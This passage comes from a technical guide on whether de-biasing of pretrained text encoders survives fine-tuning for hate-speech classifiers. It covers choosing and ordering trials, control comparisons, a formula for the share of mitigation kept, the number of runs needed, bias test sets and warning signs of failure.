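| Stormfront: RoBERTa | 51.5 | 13.4 | 3.8 | 83.7 |
| Stormfront: trained on Gab, no mitigation | 52.2 | 13.1 | 4.4 | 80.5 |
| Stormfront: trained on Gab, de-biased | 53.6 | 16.1 | 4.5 | 82.6 |

On Gab, the de-biased encoder gave the best bias scores, but the unmitigated encoder achieved more than half of the same gain over RoBERTa on news texts. On Stormfront, the de-biased encoder improved F1 but left slightly more bias than RoBERTa. Using the de-biased encoder takes little extra effort, but it may not add much once direct mitigation is in place.

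A newer option is distributionally robust optimisation. Ordinary training lowers the average loss, so a model can do badly on a small group if it does well on everyone else. The robust version lowers the loss on a mixture of the data that is unfavourable to the model, which gives poorly served groups more influence. In *RobustDebias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) applied it while training BERT models to predict hidden words, and report much less bias across several demographic traits with little loss of performance. A team would have to test whether this also holds for a classifier.

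Direct mitigation doesn't always work, though, as the DWMW tweets showed.

### An order of trials

If the data are hard to repair and direct mitigation is unavailable or would take too many resources, the team has to rely on the first team's work. It makes sense to start with the procedures that are best understood and need the fewest resources.

| Trial | Conditions that favour it | Group information needed for training |
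|---|---|---|
| plain fine-tuning | a large target dataset, or a task unlike the upstream one | none |
| frozen encoder | few labelled examples, similar texts and labels, and a mitigation that acted on the representation | none |
| L2-SP | target data that rarely mention the groups, and upstream features that suit the new task | none |
| separate modules | a module supplied by the first team, or unlabelled text in which group words are easy to swap | a word list, and group labels for some designs |

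Plain fine-tuning is the baseline because it kept some of the mitigation in Jin and colleagues' tests and no alternative reliably beat it. The team should save checkpoints and measure bias at each one. If bias is still low when accuracy stops improving, the team can stop there. If bias climbs steadily, the model is learning it from the target data.

The frozen encoder comes next because the team can train dozens of heads in the time one full fine-tuning run takes. The team should start with a linear head and choose the head's step size separately.

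L2-SP needs to be tested at several strengths. Jin and colleagues' range, 0.000001 to 100, is a sensible grid if the team plots bias against F1 for every strength. The two ends of the range also help check the code, because the weakest penalty should reproduce plain fine-tuning and a strong enough one should come close to the frozen encoder. If the strongest penalty still gives results like plain fine-tuning, either the grid stops too early or the code averages the squared weight changes instead of summing them.

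Separate modules come last because they take the most work and there is little evidence that they keep a mitigation in place during fine-tuning. A team that tries them should start with a design that freezes both the encoder and the de-biasing module.

With a large language model, the team could also use prompts without changing any weights. A mitigation already in the weights might then persist to the same degree as the biases that Sivakumar and colleagues tracked, but they didn't test such a mitigation. They found that no prompt-based mitigation worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

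### The controls

A low bias score after fine-tuning doesn't show that the mitigation survived. Three comparisons help to explain it:

- Vanilla transfer shows how biased the classifier would be if the first team had trained on the same data without mitigation.
- Direct mitigation shows roughly how much improvement is possible on this task.
- Each preservation method, applied to an encoder without mitigation, shows what freezing or L2-SP does to bias by itself.

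The last of these is the control that Jin and colleagues left out.

The first and last comparisons need an encoder trained on the upstream data without mitigation, which the second team usually can't make because it doesn't have those data. The first team could solve this by publishing an unmitigated version alongside its de-biased encoder. The original pretrained model is a poor substitute because it differs from the de-biased encoder in upstream training as well as in mitigation.

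Comparing a fine-tuned model only with the original model can be misleading, as Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) show in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*. They built a pipeline that removes strong stereotypes from a text collection and swaps gendered words to balance it. They then used LoRA to fine-tune three language models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the repaired text and, as a control, on the same kind of text without repairs.

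On RedditBias, a test where zero means no measured bias, Llama 3.1 8B scored −4.75 before fine-tuning. Its score moved to −1.41 and −1.55 after fine-tuning on two repaired versions of the text, and to −1.16 after fine-tuning on the unrepaired text. Fine-tuning alone therefore accounted for the whole improvement. It also lowered the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 60.0% to 53.6%.

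The control can also reveal damage. Görge and colleagues asked the models to complete sentences such as "The nurse is a ..." for ten occupations stereotyped as female and ten stereotyped as male. The percentages below are converted from their scores for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | Stereotypically male jobs: male completions | Stereotypically female jobs: female completions |
|---|---|---|
| original | 79% | 71% |
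| fine-tuned on unrepaired text | 80% | 60% |
| fine-tuned on repaired text | 53% | 74% |

For male jobs, the repaired text clearly helped compared with both the original model and unrepaired text. For female jobs, it seems to have changed little compared with the original model, but it did considerably worse than unrepaired text. Görge and colleagues recommend that researchers always report all three conditions. They don't report how much their results varied between runs, so the small differences on RedditBias may be noise.

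### How much of the mitigation survived

The controls make it possible to put a number on how much of the available improvement a method delivers:

share kept = (vanilla transfer − method) / (vanilla transfer − direct mitigation).

This share is 0% for a method that does no better than vanilla transfer and 100% for one that matches direct mitigation. Jin and colleagues don't calculate it, but it can be worked out from their results. On Gab, template FPRD was 14.00 with vanilla transfer and 4.20 with direct mitigation, a gap of 9.80. Plain fine-tuning from Stormfront to Gab gave 12.23, which is 1.77 lower than vanilla transfer, so its share is 1.77/9.80, or 18%. For Stormfront, the vanilla transfer and direct mitigation figures were 8.26 and 3.80.

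| Transfer and method | Share kept, templates | Share kept, news texts |
|---|---|---|
| Stormfront to Gab: plain | 18% | 59% |
| Stormfront to Gab: frozen | 63% | 122% |
| Stormfront to Gab: L2-SP | −2% | 36% |
| Gab to Stormfront: plain | 31% | 62% |
| Gab to Stormfront: frozen | 0% | −183% |
| Gab to Stormfront: L2-SP | 35% | 51% |

Plain fine-tuning is the only method with a clearly positive share in all four comparisons. Freezing gives both the best and the worst result in the table. Part of its 63% may come from freezing itself, because the vanilla transfer in the formula used a trainable encoder.

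The uncertainty is large. Over six runs, template FPRD on Gab had a standard deviation of 3.3 for plain fine-tuning and 0.8 for vanilla transfer. A rough 95% interval is −17% to 53% for the 18% share, and −28% to 91% for the 31% on Stormfront. Both intervals treat the denominator as exact, so the true uncertainty is greater. If there were also six frozen runs on Gab, and they varied as much as the plain ones, the interval for the 63% would be about 28% to 98%.

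The formula breaks down when direct mitigation doesn't help. On the dialect tweets, vanilla transfer was 78.98% accurate and adversarial direct mitigation 77.53%. The frozen encoder, at 64.80%, would get a share of

(78.98 − 64.80) / (78.98 − 77.53) = 978%,

while plain fine-tuning, the best of the three at 81.24%, would get −156%. The ranking comes out backwards because the denominator has the wrong sign. Other ratios have a similar weakness. *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?* (2025) divides the change in a bias score by the original score, and notes that the result is undefined when the original score is zero. A team should calculate the share only if direct mitigation clearly beats vanilla transfer, and report the plain differences in any case.

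### How many runs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d between two methods at the usual 0.05 level, a team needs about

n = 8(σ₁² + σ₂²)/d²

runs of each, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations between runs. With the spreads on Gab, detecting the 1.77-point advantage of plain fine-tuning over vanilla transfer would take about 30 runs of each. The 4.41-point difference between frozen and plain would take about nine, if both vary equally. Three runs, the number behind many of Jin and colleagues' results, can reveal only large effects.

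Checking accuracy won't show whether a run is typical. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recogniser with a frozen audio encoder six times, changing only the random seed. The word error rate varied by 0.04 percentage points on held-out speech similar to the training data. On a different collection, it varied by 8.57 points, and the seed that scored best on the familiar speech scored worst on this collection. For Black speakers, the group with the highest error rates, results varied by 4.68 points between seeds, whereas the usual confidence interval from one run was 1.76 points wide.

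A larger test set doesn't fix this. When Ginjala and colleagues expanded one test set from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the confidence interval for a single run became nine times narrower, but the variation between seeds hardly changed. On their main measure, a seed tended to have a similar effect in every configuration they tried, so a team can use the same seeds for every method and compare the methods seed by seed.

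Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, traced most of the variation in fairness between runs to the order in which the model sees the training examples. Fairness scores also changed a lot from one epoch to the next within a run, while F1 stayed stable. They suggest using the variation between epochs to estimate the variation between runs with little compute. Their networks were small and trained for 300 epochs, so this method suits a head on a frozen encoder better than a language model that trains for five epochs. They also showed that a suitable data order can change the fairness gap within one epoch, so if a team reports only its fairest run, the result may just reflect a favourable data order.

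Variation between seeds may be a smaller problem for some biases in large models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two language models with three seeds each and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by how a question is framed. The biases varied somewhat with the seed but depended much more on the pretrained model.

A significance test should also use the number of runs as its sample size. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) describes an initial test comparing embedding models on biographies that treated up to 290 million pairs of biographies as independent, although they came from a few thousand people. The test gave a p-value of practically zero for a trivial difference of 0.0046, and Yadav replaced it with a comparison across 28 professions. The same mistake is easy to make with template sentences,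 because thousands of them share the same few patterns.

### Choosing the bias test

A large external test set is still necessary, because FPRD adds up the sampling errors for each group. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags exactly 10% of harmless posts about each of 25 groups, so its true FPRD is zero. If the test set has 50 harmless posts for each group, chance alone moves each measured rate by about 3.4 points on average, and the measured FPRD is about 85 points. With 500 texts for each group, roughly what the *New York Times* set provides, it would be about 27 points. A team should compare FPRD only between models tested on the same texts, and shouldn't expect it to reach zero.

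The make-up of the test set matters as well as its size. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) uses census data to test bias mitigation methods based on language models, with both a balanced and a random test set. On the random set, the gap in positive predictions was on average 138% larger and the gap in true positive rates 50% larger. A balanced test set helps show whether a model reacts to a group word, but the team also needs a sample of the posts its classifier will process.

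Two tests of the same bias can even show changes in opposite directions. Morch and Braun (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models*, fine-tuned eight models on text from queer communities and a left-leaning newspaper, then measured how often each model preferred a stereotyped sentence to its counterpart. XLM-RoBERTa's rate fell by 2.8 points on sentences translated from English but rose by 14.2 points on sentences based on a survey of queer German speakers. XLM-MLM's rate rose by 17.2 points on the translated set and fell by 5.4 points on the survey set.

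The team should also test for biases that the first team didn't target. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applies four mitigation methods to ten language models and reports that reducing one kind of bias often affected others. In most runs, the mitigation also made the model significantly worse overall.

### A lower limit on accuracy

A classifier can score well on bias because it classifies poorly. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* gives an example from language modelling, in which a rival method called BiasEdit reduced bias considerably but language ability fell significantly in every model. To avoid choosing such a model, the team should set a minimum F1 before it looks at any bias scores.

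The size of the allowed loss can decide which method wins. If Jin and colleagues had allowed a loss of two points compared with plain fine-tuning of the de-biased encoder, they would have had to reject all three frozen encoders, as well as direct mitigation on both hate-speech datasets, where it produced the lowest template scores. A limit of five points would have admitted the frozen encoder transferred from Stormfront to Gab, which scored 4.5 points lower, and direct mitigation on Stormfront, which scored 4.9 lower. The choice of limit depends on how much harm a missed hateful post does compared with the removal of a harmless one, and the people who run the site can judge that better than the people who train the model.

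F1 can stay the same when the balance between false positives and false negatives changes, so the team should also record recall and the share of texts that the classifier flags.

### Signs of failure

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder's weights barely change, but bias is high | The new head uses group information that the mitigation left behind, or the mitigation depended on the old head | Train a probe for the group; if the old head is available, reattach it and measure bias again |
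| Bias is low, but F1 has collapsed | The classifier gives nearly every text the same answer | Check recall and the share of texts flagged |
| The frozen model classifies poorly and its training loss is still falling | The head's step size is too small | Train the head for longer, with larger steps |
| A frozen encoder produces different vectors after training | Batch normalisation or weight decay is still changing it | Compare the vectors in evaluation mode and correct the settings |
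| Bias starts low and rises at each checkpoint | The target data reward the use of group information | Compare label rates with and without group words, then reweight |
| Bias is lower than in the original model, but no lower than with vanilla transfer | Fine-tuning itself changed the score | Don't credit the mitigation |
| Bias varies widely between seeds while F1 is stable | Few target examples mention the group | Run more seeds and collect more examples |

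The first sign, a small change in the weights, is easy to misread because little of the bias mitigation may survive even then, as with L2-SP. Changes in the representation may be more informative. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) measures whether fine-tuning moves a group closer to negative attributes in a model's internal activations, using the original model as the reference.

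Such measures can also mislead. In Yadav's audit, one type of fine-tuning seemed to increase gender bias sharply, but the result was unstable and sometimes reversed after the embeddings were re-centred. The team can use changes in the representation to decide where to look, but it still has to measure the classifier's decisions.

With adversarial de-biasing in particular, the classifier may collapse. When Jin and colleagues used it to reduce bias towards group words on Gab and Stormfront, the resulting classifiers were so poor that the team left them out of its main results. A second team that receives an encoder trained this way should check that the encoder can still learn the target task before spending time on how to preserve it.
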